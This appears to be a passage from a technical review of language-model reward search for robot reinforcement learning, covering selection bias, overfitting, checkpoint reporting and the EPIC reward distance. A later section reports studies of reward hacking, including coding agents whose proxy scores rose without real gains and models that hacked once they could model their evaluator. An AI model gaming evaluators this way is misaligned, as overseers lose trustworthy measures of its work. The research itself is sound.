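REvolve was the strongest method on every benchmark except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. No other method consistently beat the rest by a clear margin. REvolve ran with programmed scores instead of its human evaluators, so its lead can't come from better human judgement. The lead supports Hazra and colleagues' argument that a search should keep more than one promising candidate, but REvolve differs from Eureka in several other ways that could also explain it.

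RDA, the only one of the six that never used the benchmark's own measures during the search, was less consistent on Assistax and HumanoidBench. The researchers suspect that its vision-language judge could not detect success on these tasks from images. CARD did worse than the others, though by less than the researchers expected, and it used only about a tenth of their simulation steps.

The comparison did not include policies trained with the benchmarks' human-written rewards. It can therefore rank the search methods, but it does not retest Eureka's claim to outperform human experts.

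### Thirty design choices

The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied. They used nine Meta-World and MuJoCo tasks with five seeds each, and only four choices clearly helped.

| Design choice | Effect on the search |
|---|---|
| Peak own-reward checkpoint | The system scores the saved policy that earned the most under its own candidate reward, instead of the last policy |
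| Summarised feedback | The language model receives a summary of the evaluation |
| Task success as F | The search ranks candidates by whether their policies complete the task |
| Four-turn history | The prompt includes four turns of the earlier exchange |

The checkpoint choice matters because a policy can get worse late in training. If a policy succeeds in 80% of episodes halfway through and in 30% at the end, scoring the last policy could eliminate a reward that had worked well. If the return under the candidate reward also fell, the system could find the better policy by choosing the checkpoint with the highest return, without using F. But if the reward is faulty, the system may choose the policy that exploits it most and then give that policy a low score.

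The benefit of ranking by task success is less surprising. Six of the nine tasks come from Meta-World, where the final measure is also task success, so ranking by it selects for what the researchers report.

Several more elaborate ideas showed no clear benefit, including starting from the best earlier policy, dividing the candidates into islands and reporting each reward component separately. Revising the best reward found so far, rather than the latest round's best, did not clearly help either.

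A choice with an unclear result may still have an effect. Some choices may help on one task and hurt on another, and nine tasks are too few to detect small improvements. Conversely, if all 30 choices were useless, about one would still look helpful by chance at the usual 95% level, so one of the four successes could be a false positive.

The result for component feedback seems to conflict with the 28.6% loss that Ma and colleagues found without reward reflection, but both may be right because the tests differed. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 on Isaac tasks, and removing reflection had its largest effect on robots with many joints. The later test used Claude Opus 5 on a robot arm and simple simulated bodies.

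### Two simple recipes

The researchers next looked for a better combination of choices by starting from RDA and trying 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks that the published methods had not solved. The last configuration, which they named ERA-U, had a success rate 0.21 higher than RDA's (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32).

ERA-U adds five things to RDA:

- The language model describes the idea behind a reward as well as writing the code.
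- The system scores the peak own-reward checkpoint.
- The vision-language judge gives continuous scores, taken twice.
- The judge sees state data from the simulator as well as images.
- The current best reward stays in place until another one beats it.

A second version, ERA-S, differs only in ranking candidates by the reference reward, or on Meta-World by task success, instead of by the judge's ratings. The researchers did not tune it further.

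All the methods were ranked by comparing every seed of one method with every seed of another on the same task. The higher score won each comparison, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the wins into ratings. Over the 21 tasks, ERA-S came first, clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U came second, clearly ahead of RDA. The order of ERA-U and REvolve is less certain, because ERA-U is also reported to have beaten every supervised method except REvolve. The ratings don't reflect the size of each win, so a method that is slightly better everywhere can rank as high as one with large leads.

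As in Eureka's comparison with human rewards, one side had more tuning. The researchers tried 24 versions of their own method, but ran the others at a budget for which nobody had tuned them. They partly addressed this by redoing the ranking without the four tuning tasks, and then without all seven tasks they had used at any point in development. ERA-S and ERA-U stayed in first and second place both times.

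It is harder to tell which of the five additions caused the improvement. Of the five, only the checkpoint choice was among the four changes that had clearly helped in the earlier test. The configuration that ERA-U developed from was only 0.01 ahead of RDA. The final step added the checkpoint choice, switched off early stopping and raised the number of training runs to 40, so the improvement could have come from any of these changes.

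The search also shows how noisy such comparisons are. An early configuration checked before training that each reward gave a higher total to an expert policy than to a random one, and stopped unpromising training runs early. It led RDA by 0.13. The lead was 0.00 without early stopping and with more than twice as much training. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates over the whole search.

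### Many candidates or many rounds

A designer with a budget of 80 candidates can train them all at once or spread them over several rounds, with feedback between rounds. The researchers tested this with Eureka on the ten Meta-World tasks, comparing the best success rate any candidate had reached by the end. The table shows the difference from five rounds of 16, the arrangement Ma and colleagues used. The last column covers the three tasks with the most room for improvement.

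| Arrangement of 80 candidates | All ten tasks (95% interval) | Three unsolved tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One round of 80 | +0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Ten rounds of 8 | +0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) | +0.05 (−0.04 to 0.12) |
| Rounds of 40, 20, 10, 5 and 5 | +0.02 (0.00 to 0.03) | +0.06 (0.01 to 0.11) |
| Rounds of 5, 5, 10, 20 and 40 | +0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | +0.10 (0.03 to 0.16) |

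How the 80 drafts were divided into rounds made little difference. Eighty first drafts written without feedback did at least as well as five rounds of 16, the weakest option. A single round is also more practical for a laboratory with enough computers, which can run all 80 training runs at the same time.

Feedback mattered more when the search was limited to 16 candidates. Splitting them into rounds differently still made no difference on seven tasks, but a single round of 16 did worst on the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object).

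How much feedback can improve the search depends on the difficulty of the task. If 20% of first drafts work, 16 drafts have a 97% chance of including at least one that works, so feedback can add almost nothing. If only 1% work, that chance falls to 15%. If the designer instead trains eight drafts first, and feedback from them raises the chance for each of the next eight from 1% to 10%, the search has a 60% chance of success.

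This may explain why Ma and colleagues found revision essential in 2023. Two robot hands are harder to control than one arm, and GPT-4 probably wrote fewer good first drafts than Claude Opus 5. But nobody has run both models on both sets of tasks, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributed.

Wang and colleagues also compared selection with revision. For selection, they had the language model write three independent rewards, ran a short trial with each and then trained fully with the best. On DoorKey-8×8, selection reached 92.3%, compared with 58.3% for a single draft and 97.6% for revision. Selection alone therefore achieved most of revision's gain over a single draft. On KeyCorridor, revision had the higher average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

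### The writer model and the benchmarks

*A Bird's-Eye View* used a single model to write all the rewards and to judge the policies for RDA and ERA-U, and did not test whether its conclusions hold for other models. A weaker model makes more coding errors, so checks and repairs that added little here could matter much more. When Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 in Eureka, its scores fell, but it still matched or beat the human rewards on most Isaac tasks.

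The models may also have been trained on information about these tasks. The reference rewards for these benchmarks are public, so leaving them out of the prompt does not remove them from a model's training data. Ma and colleagues could argue that their benchmarks appeared around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ends. Claude Opus 5 is much newer than MuJoCo (2012) and Meta-World (2019), and the researchers acknowledge that information about the tasks may have leaked. If a model can reproduce good rewards from its training data, its first drafts will be unusually strong, and feedback will look less useful than it would be on a new task. A single round may therefore not be enough for a laboratory with an unusual robot.

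Both studies used only simulated robots. A faulty candidate cost them some computing time, and they could afford to train thousands of policies.

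## Telling a better reward from a lucky or overfitted one

The more reward functions a search tries, the more likely it is that at least one scores well by luck. Two policies trained with the same reward function rarely end up equally good, because training starts from a random network and explores at random. The task score is also imprecise, because it comes from a limited number of test episodes. The highest-scoring candidate may therefore have been lucky rather than have a better reward function than the others.

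Wang and colleagues unintentionally produced an example of such luck when they removed one warning rule at a time from their revision procedure and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. Without the rule for stalled learning, success on KeyCorridor fell from 71% to 18%. But the trial runs were too short for that rule to issue a warning, so the whole 53-point difference came from chance variation in the rewards the model wrote and in training.

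### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a language model writes 16 equally good reward functions. Each would average a success rate of 0.60 over many training runs, but scores from single runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is about 0.78, even though its average over many runs is still 0.60. With 80 such candidates, the winner's expected score rises to about 0.84, and with 400, the number from five Eureka searches, it rises to about 0.90.

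Real candidates differ in quality. Suppose that their true success rates also vary around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The measured scores now have a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.10²), or 0.141, and the best of 16 measures about 0.85. How much of its lead over the average is real depends on how much of the variance comes from quality:

true lead ≈ measured lead × (variance from quality / total variance)

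In this example, half of the measured lead is real, so a measured lead of 0.25 corresponds to a true lead of about 0.12, and the winner's true score is about 0.72.

| Search | Winner's measured score | Winner's true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 equal candidates | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 80 equal candidates | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 16 candidates of varying quality | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 80 candidates of varying quality | 0.94 | 0.77 |
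| 16 of varying quality, five seeds each | 0.79 | 0.76 |

More candidates lead to a better reward, but the measured score rises about twice as fast as the true score. These figures are approximate, especially near 1, where a success rate can't follow a normal distribution.

The simplest remedy is to train five new policies under the winning reward, each with a fresh seed. Their average is centred on the true value because these runs played no part in the selection, and its standard error is 0.10/√5, or 0.045. The true value is also uncertain given a search score of 0.85, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. A designer who saw 0.85 in the search should therefore expect about 0.72 after retraining, usually between 0.64 and 0.81, even if nothing has gone wrong.

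Retraining the winner corrects the estimate of its performance, but a better candidate that had an unlucky run stays discarded. Training all 16 candidates on five seeds each would improve both the estimate and the choice, but takes 80 runs. In the table, training 80 different candidates once each leads to a slightly better reward for the same effort, as long as the designer then retrains the winner. If training were noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.30, training 16 candidates five times each would be the better choice, giving a winner worth 0.71 instead of 0.68.

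A designer who needs only the policy can skip retraining and test the existing policy on new episodes, because a lucky training run still produces a good policy. The luck matters when someone wants to reuse the reward or claims that one reward or search method is better than another.

### How much of the difference comes from the reward

The worked example assumes that quality accounts for half the variance. Wang and colleagues estimated the actual share on four tasks by training policies under five model-written reward functions with the same five seeds, for 25 runs per task. Differences between rewards that hold across every seed come from the reward, while differences between seeds that hold across every reward come from the seed. The remaining variance includes luck that affects only one combination of reward and seed.

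| Task | Share from reward (95% interval) | Share from seed (95% interval) | Remainder (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66 to 100) | 0% (0 to 13) | 4% (0 to 26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0 to 90) | 0% (0 to 51) | 50% (6 to 94) |
| Reacher (simulated two-joint arm) | 19% (0 to 70) | 23% (0 to 100) | 57% (0 to 86) |
| Hopper | 7% (0 to 63) | 30% (0 to 81) | 63% (13 to 93) |

By the formula above, a winner on DoorKey-8×8 would keep nearly all of its lead after retraining, while a winner on Hopper would keep about 7% of it. A search on Hopper that trains each candidate once would therefore select mostly for luck. But the intervals are so wide that the reward could account for more than half of the variance on Hopper, or almost none on KeyCorridor. The shares also depend on how much the five rewards differ, since five nearly identical programs would give a share close to zero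 on any task.

The experiment in which Wang and colleagues used short trials to choose the best of three drafts is consistent with this. On DoorKey-8×8, most single drafts either worked or failed completely, and the average success rate was 58.3%. If 58.3% of drafts work, the chance that at least one of three works is 1 − 0.417³, or 93%. Selection reached a success rate of 92.3%, so the short trials must have identified a working draft almost every time there was one. On KeyCorridor, single drafts averaged 31.2%, for which the same calculation gives 67%, and selection reached 60.1%.

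There was much less to gain on Hopper. Returns under single drafts averaged 485, with a standard deviation of about 100 points. If only 7% of that variance comes from the reward, the standard deviation due to the reward is about 27 points, and always picking the best of three rewards would add only about 23 points. Only four of the ten Hopper runs produced valid code, too few to confirm this estimate.

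Selection therefore works when the drafts differ widely and a short trial shows the difference. It can also be combined with revision. In another test, the model wrote two rewards and revised the better one twice without warnings, and the best of the four went on to full training. Average success was 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. Revision guided by warnings averaged 94.6% and 46.5% with the same number of model calls and the same maximum number of episodes. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

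### Rewards tuned to one learner

Testing on fresh seeds does not reveal every kind of overfitting, because a reward may do well on every seed with PPO and fail with another algorithm. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) calls a reward overfitted to a set of learning conditions if it beats some other reward under those conditions but loses to it over a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments.

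In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Only four reported no suboptimal behaviour after training, so about 83% had seen some, slightly less than the 89% that Ma and colleagues quote from the survey.

Booth and colleagues ran their main experiment on a version of the food-and-water grid in which episodes last 200 steps and the score counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry. They tried 5,196 reward functions, each made of four numbers as in the 2009 experiment, and trained ten agents under each with Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates the Q-values directly. They ranked the functions by the agents' total score over all of training, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. To compare algorithms, they used 107 reward functions that human experts had written.

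Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Conditions compared | Reward functions | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
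| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Four other pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A τ of 0.07 means that the two rankings agree on about 53 or 54 pairs out of 100, barely more than the 50 expected by chance. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in the other three combinations of hunger and thirst. In 1,000 further training runs, agents using it averaged about 13,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,000 at 0.8.

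Part of the disagreement may be noise. With ten runs per reward, two rankings made under identical conditions would not agree perfectly either, and comparing them would show how high τ could get. Many of the 5,196 functions are also arbitrary combinations of numbers that no designer would consider.

The follow-up runs show selection bias. Booth and colleagues chose one reward function because it had scored 232,055 with DDQN, another deep learning algorithm, and only 107 with A2C. When they trained 30 more agents with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference was real, but a little over half its original size. The function that had scored best of the 5,196 at a discount factor of 0.8 averaged about 88,000 over 1,000 new runs. The function that had scored best at 0.99 averaged about 107,000 at 0.8, so the original top score at 0.8 was partly luck. This result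 is also encouraging because it shows that some rewards work well across several settings.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, to train the best agent they could on the same task in about an hour. Participants chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings. The ten best would receive a bonus. Participants tried an average of 4.1 reward functions, and all but one added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain score.

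To test for overfitting, the researchers retrained agents under all of a participant's reward functions with PPO, DDQN and A2C at standard settings. They counted a participant as having overfitted if an earlier reward function clearly beat the submitted one with at least one of the three algorithms. By this measure, 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted. The 22 exclude eight participants who had tried only one reward function or submitted one that failed even in the easiest layouts. One participant discarded a function that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

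This definition of overfitting is broad because it gives the discarded rewards several chances to outperform the selected one and does not account for the algorithm and settings the participant chose. A participant whose final combination of reward, algorithm and settings worked well would still count as having overfitted.

The findings on invalid rewards don't depend on any learning algorithm, because Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each submitted reward directly from the rules of the grid. They then checked whether that policy scored as well as the best policy under the plain score. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the experts had submitted a reward that made the wrong behaviour optimal in at least one layout.

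One of these rewards gave 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for being neither, and −0.05 for being both. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.5 per step. If the food is nine steps away, a successful trip earns 0.5 per step on the way there, 1 per step for about ten steps of eating until thirst returns, and −0.05 per step on the way back. The total is about 14 points in 28 steps, which is also 0.5 per step. But the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step, so about six in ten trips fail before it can eat, and staying at the water earns more. If the food is three steps away, a successful trip earns about 0.7 per step and most trips succeed. The reward therefore works in the second layout but not in the first.

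Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants rated how good each state was and used the ratings as rewards, and they trace such errors to this habit. Only 30% mentioned that the agent adds up its rewards over time. For example, being hungry but not thirsty is better than being both, but a positive reward for that state gives the agent an incentive to stay in it.

### What carries over to automated search

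The experiment with 5,196 rewards did not depend on human designers, so its result could apply to rewards from any source. An automated search has more opportunity to overfit than a person who tries four rewards, because it may try 80 under a single algorithm and always keeps the highest-scoring one. Ma and colleagues cite the dependence on the algorithm as a reason for reward reflection, which gives the language model feedback on how well PPO optimised each term. This feedback helps the search, but each revision also adapts the reward further to PPO.

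Language models, like the people in the user study, probably tend to write rewards that rate states. Many model-written rewards are sums of terms that score the current state, and the per-step bonuses that Wang and colleagues found are the same mistake as the reward for standing at the water. But nobody has counted how often language models make this mistake under the conditions of the user study, so the 53% figure applies only to those 30 people and that task.

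There are also reasons to expect less overfitting than Booth and colleagues found. Their reward consisted of four numbers and gave the agent no information about where the food was, so small changes in the numbers may matter more than they would in a reward with a distance term. They also scored performance over the whole of training, which penalises slow learning, while Eureka scores the policies that training produces. Booth and colleagues studied only one task, which they list as a limitation.

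The most direct test with model-written rewards suggests better transfer. In *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a language model wrote additional inputs for the policy and an additional reward, and the search selected them using the algorithm TD3. The same inputs and reward still improved results when used with PPO and SAC, without a new search. The selected program was therefore useful beyond TD3, but it might not have won a search with PPO, and some of the benefit may have come from the additional inputs rather than the reward.

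Eureka, the experiments by Wang and colleagues, and the comparison in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* don't answer the question, because each used only one algorithm per benchmark. A direct test would be to train policies on the 16 candidates from one round of a finished search, using a second algorithm and three seeds per candidate, and compare the new ranking with the original. This would require 48 training runs, fewer than a single Eureka search.

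### Reporting the best checkpoint

Selection also happens within a training run. Ma and colleagues retrained Eureka's final rewards in five new runs, which removed the luck of the search. But in each run they saved the policy at ten checkpoints and took the highest of the ten scores, then reported the average of these highest scores over the five runs.

Suppose a policy has a steady success rate of 0.60 and the designer tests each checkpoint on 100 episodes. Chance makes the scores vary by about 0.05, and the best of ten is expected to be 0.68. Averaging the best scores from five runs does not remove the extra 0.08, because picking the best checkpoint raises the expected score in every run.

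Ma and colleagues used the same number of checkpoints for every method, which makes the comparison fairer but still favors rewards with less stable scores. If the scores under another reward vary by 0.10 around the same average of 0.60, its best checkpoint is expected to score 0.75, so this reward would look 0.07 better than the more stable one. Some of that advantage may be real if the policy itself improves and deteriorates during training, because a designer can keep the best checkpoint.

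The designer can separate real improvement from luck by picking the checkpoint on one set of test episodes and reporting its score on another. Separate sets are also advisable when the system picks the checkpoint by its return under the candidate reward instead of by F, as in the option that helped in *A Bird's-Eye View*. Easy starting positions can raise both the return and F if both are measured on the same episodes.

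### Confirming a winner

Confirmation begins once the search is over and the reward is fixed. The designer trains policies with that reward, changing one condition at a time, and does the same with a comparison reward, such as the reference reward or the model's first draft. Without the comparison, a drop in performance could just mean that the new condition is harder.

| What the designer changes | Likely meaning if the winner loses its lead |
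|---|---|
| Training seeds | The winner was lucky in the search |
| Learning algorithm | The reward suits the first algorithm in particular |
| Starting states or layout | The reward or the policy works only in the conditions of the search |
| Score | F leaves out something that matters |

Five fresh seeds are enough to reveal a large overestimate, but not to separate two similar rewards. With a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs, the difference between two averages of five has a standard error of 0.063. A true difference of 0.05 would need about 32 seeds per reward to reach twice its standard error. If the designer also retrains several runners-up and picks the best reward, this is another round of selection, so the final figure should come from new seeds.

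The second algorithm should differ substantially from the first, and the designer should tune its settings using F or the comparison reward, not the winning reward. Failing this test does not rule out using the policy the search produced, but it is a reason not to publish the reward as a general solution or use it for a later version of the robot with a different training setup.

Testing the trained policy from new starting states shows whether it generalises. Training new policies from those states is also worthwhile, because it can reveal a reward like the one in the food-and-water grid, whose best policy changes with the distance between two objects.

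The most important additional test is a score that was not used for selection, because the reward and the selection metric can omit the same thing, and the other tests may not reveal it. For example, a reward that makes a robot arm press too hard may do so on every seed and with every algorithm. The extra score can be peak contact force, ratings by people who have not seen the search results, or a second measure from the benchmark.

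Designers can also examine the reward function itself. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward's ranking of sets of recorded behaviour matches a person's, and warns that the measure becomes unreliable if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they want. Similarly, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend checking that when people agree one drive is better than another, the reward ranks them the same way. They applied their checks to published rewards for self-driving cars and found that at least 13 of 19 studies used reward shaping. They advise designers to keep shaping separate from the reward that defines the task, and to tune only the shaping to help the agent learn.

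A report on a selected reward should give the number of candidates tried, including those from abandoned searches, so that readers can estimate how much luck to expect. If the scores of 16 candidates have noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, a winner 0.18 above the average is no evidence that the candidates differ, because luck alone would produce a lead of about that size. The report should also give the number of confirmation attempts. If a designer returns to the search after each failed confirmation until a reward passes, the confirmation has become another round of selection, and the result needs to be tested with new seeds and a new score.

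## What the selected reward asks for when training goes further

Retraining with new seeds and a second algorithm tests whether a reward works again with roughly the same amount of training, but reveals little about the policy that maximizes the reward. If a reward was selected only because training stopped before the agent found a loophole, longer or better training can lower the task score.

### More reward, lower score

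In the five-cell corridor with the bonus of 0.2 for entering B, a policy that walks straight to the goal has a task score of 100% and a return of 1.06. A policy that goes in and out of B forever has a return of 2.05, almost twice as much.

To switch, the agent only has to discover that turning back at B is worth more than walking on. From B, walking to the goal is worth 0.95² = 0.90, while going back to A and then walking to the goal is worth 0.95 × 1.06 = 1.00. A learning algorithm that estimates both values correctly will make the agent turn back at B. The agent faces the same choice every time it reaches B, so it never gets past that cell. Its return doubles, but its task score drops from 100% to zero.

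An agent that rarely tries going back from B may never learn this, and so may keep its perfect score. If the designer later adds exploration or trains the agent for longer, the score drops sharply, and the designer may well blame the new settings instead of the reward.

Skalse and colleagues call rewards without this problem unhackable. According to *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), a stand-in reward is unhackable relative to the true reward if raising the expected return under the stand-in can never lower the expected return under the true one. The bonus for entering B fails this condition relative to the plain goal reward. The potential of 0.2 in B meets it because it changes no policy's return from A.

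### Stronger agents under faulty rewards

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied this effect in 2022 by training agents of varying ability under misspecified rewards. They varied model size, action resolution, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned more of the misspecified reward and less of the true reward than weaker agents did. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of ability and the true reward fell sharply. Such changes are difficult to monitor for because measurements on weaker agents may not predict them. The researchers therefore proposed the task of detecting aberrant policies and tested several simple detectors.

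*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists three types of reward error: misweighting, ontological errors and scope errors. In misweighting, the reward includes the right quantities in the wrong proportions, as when a dangerous spike in contact force barely changes a total over 1,000 steps. In an ontological error, the reward measures a different quantity from the one that matters, such as upright forward movement instead of walking. In a scope error, the reward measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time, for example by counting only the collisions in front of a robot.

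Reward searches are prone to this effect because they often test candidate rewards on weaker agents than those that will be trained with the selected reward. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers who work by trial and error typically train longer with the final reward than with earlier versions. Liu and colleagues reported doing this in their test of MLREF.

*SpecBench* (2026) tested language-model coding agents on tasks with a stand-in score that could differ from real success. The stand-in score rose without a real gain in 73.8% of evaluations on Kernel-Bench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench. The gap between stand-in success and real success grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Having the agents review their own work helped on Kernel-Bench only in a narrow range of settings, and one version raised the rate on ALE-Bench from 44.1% to 64.8%. The agents were working through tasks rather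 than learning a robot policy, so these figures support the general pattern but do not predict how fast a robot's score would fall.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a threshold in model size for reward hacking in one language-model environment. Visible hacking appeared only in models that could also model the evaluator when probed directly. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored highest on this probe but hacked less often than the other instruction-tuned models. A low rate of hacking therefore does not prove that a model lacks the ability.

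*Robust Optimization* also proposes training a policy against a set of plausible rewards that all correlate sufficiently with the true one, as a defence. The policy then gains less from exploiting a loophole in only one of them. The better candidates from a reward search could form such a set, but this would not help if they all leave out the same thing.

The evidence from reward searches on robots is more reassuring. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, one of the four design choices that clearly helped was scoring the checkpoint with the highest return under the candidate's own reward. This would have been a mistake if the task score F usually fell as the reward R rose, so the two probably rose together more often than they diverged on those nine tasks, with a million simulation steps per policy. The final policies of Liu and colleagues also kept high average scores after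 more than six times as much training as the candidates had received.

Eureka's published scores can't settle the question, because Ma and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later decline.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Judging a reward by the policy it produces can hide a fault even when training succeeds. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. Suppose a user likes X best, then Y, then Z, but the reward ranks them X, Z, Y. As long as the agent can reach X, it behaves perfectly. If something later blocks X, the agent goes to Z, the outcome the user likes least.

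They therefore proposed comparing reward functions directly, using a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The calculation requires a second reward for comparison and a collection of transitions, meaning moves from one state to the next. It first converts each reward R into a standard form C that removes potential-based shaping:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, u, x′) − R(s, u, x′) − γR(x, u, x′)]

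x and x′ are states and u is an action, all drawn at random, and E is the average over these draws. If the designer raises the potential of s by 1, the reward for leaving s falls by 1, but the average of −R(s, u, x′) rises by 1 and cancels the change. The term for s′ works the same way, and the last term removes constant shifts.

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over the collection of transitions and turns it into a distance:

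D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping, a positive scale factor or a constant. It is about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

The table below compares four rewards for the corridor with the plain goal reward, weighting the eight possible moves equally. The plain correlation uses the unmodified rewards, without the first step of EPIC.

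| Addition to the goal reward | Plain correlation | EPIC distance | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential rising from 0 in A to 0.75 in D | 0.38 | 0 | Walks to the goal |
| Bonus of 0.09 for entering B | 0.99 | 0.06 | Walks to the goal |
| Bonus of 0.10 for entering B | 0.99 | 0.07 | Goes in and out of B |
| Bonus of 0.20 for entering B | 0.97 | 0.13 | Goes in and out of B |

The EPIC distance correctly shows that the potential is harmless, although the potential has the lowest plain correlation of the four. But the distance barely changes when the bonus rises from 0.09 to 0.10, even though the best policy switches from reaching the goal to never reaching it. A small distance therefore doesn't prove that two rewards have the same best policy.

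Gleave and colleagues do prove a limit on the damage. An agent that follows the best policy for the wrong reward loses at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the root mean square of the true reward. K is a factor that grows if the best policies often make moves that are rare in the collection of transitions. With the bonus of 0.20, K is at least 8, and the limit comes to more than 100. The agent can't lose more than 0.86, the value of reaching the goal, so the limit is useless here. It becomes informative only at much smaller distances. *STARC* (2023) contains a proof that no metric of the EPIC type is sound, which would require a small distance to guarantee a small loss relative to the range of possible returns.

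The choice of transitions used to compare rewards matters at least as much. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze in which the agent must get around a wall. Mirage matches the true reward almost everywhere, but it gives more reward near a remote spot than at the goal. On transitions from an expert policy, its distance from the true reward was 0.00005, because the expert never went near that spot. On a mixture of expert and random behaviour, the distance was 0.397. Policies trained under Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained under the true reward.

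Another result from the same maze points to a risk for searches that pass a policy on from one reward to the next. One method learned a reward and a policy together, and the policy did well, with a return of −5.4. New policies trained from scratch under the finished reward averaged −27.3. The fault showed up in the EPIC distance, which was more than 0.4 under each of the three sets of transitions.

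Another problem with EPIC is that its first step can evaluate rewards on impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises this because learned rewards are inaccurate on inputs unlike their training data. A reward program also returns a number for an impossible transition, such as a cube jumping across the table between two steps, and these numbers can affect the EPIC distance.

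### Selected rewards and the reference reward

*A Bird's-Eye View* used EPIC to test whether repeated revision brings model-written rewards closer to the reference reward. The researchers ran Eureka, RDA, CARD and the Gran Turismo system for five rounds with ten seeds, on ten Meta-World and four MuJoCo tasks. They measured the distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward on 1,024 transitions from a competent policy.

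| | Meta-World | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of selected rewards | About 0.2 (Gran Turismo system: 0.3) | 0.3 to 0.45 |
| Distance of random rewards | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Change over five rounds | Slight rise, at most 0.06 | Eureka +0.06, RDA +0.08, Gran Turismo system flat, CARD −0.10 |
| Rank correlation between distance and score | −0.08 | +0.08 |

A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92, so the language model's rewards resembled the reference from the start. On Meta-World, revision significantly reduced the distance in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and significantly increased it in ten. CARD's improvement on MuJoCo came from two tasks on which its first rewards were hardly closer to the reference than random ones.

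EPIC distance from the reference reward also failed to predict which rewards scored well, although correlations on individual tasks reached 0.4 in either direction. The score depends on how easily PPO learns from a reward, which EPIC does not measure. The reference reward is also only one of many that can teach a task, and closeness to a reference is worth little if the reference has loopholes. In HumanoidBench, a different benchmark, a robot could collect much of the reference reward by hopping backwards.

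The analysis also does not show that the selected rewards are free of loopholes. The transitions came only from competent policies, as they did in the test that Mirage passed with a distance of almost zero. All four methods also stopped training early based on the benchmark score, so any later decline could not affect which rewards the search kept.

### New ideas or an unchecked objective

Ma and colleagues regard the weak and sometimes negative correlations between Eureka's rewards and human-written ones as a sign of novelty. They suggest that human rewards are less likely to be near optimal on hard tasks, which leaves more room for different rewards to be better.

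Some evidence supports this reading. A useful reward need not resemble the measure of success, as the thirst penalty in the food-and-water grid showed. Eureka's rewards also led to higher scores in new training runs, not just in those run during the search.

But a low correlation is poor evidence of novelty. In the corridor, the harmless potential correlates far less with the goal reward than the bonus that ruins the best policy does. Eureka's unusual rewards may therefore contain new ideas, or familiar ones with different shaping. They may also set an objective that would lead to unacceptable behavior if training continued until it was fully optimized.

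The negatively correlated reward for turning an object works only by an accident of how simulators store rotations. The search could not distinguish this accident from a sound design using the score alone. Before using a reward selected this way to train later policies, the designer should find out which behaviour maximizes it.

### Inspecting the reward

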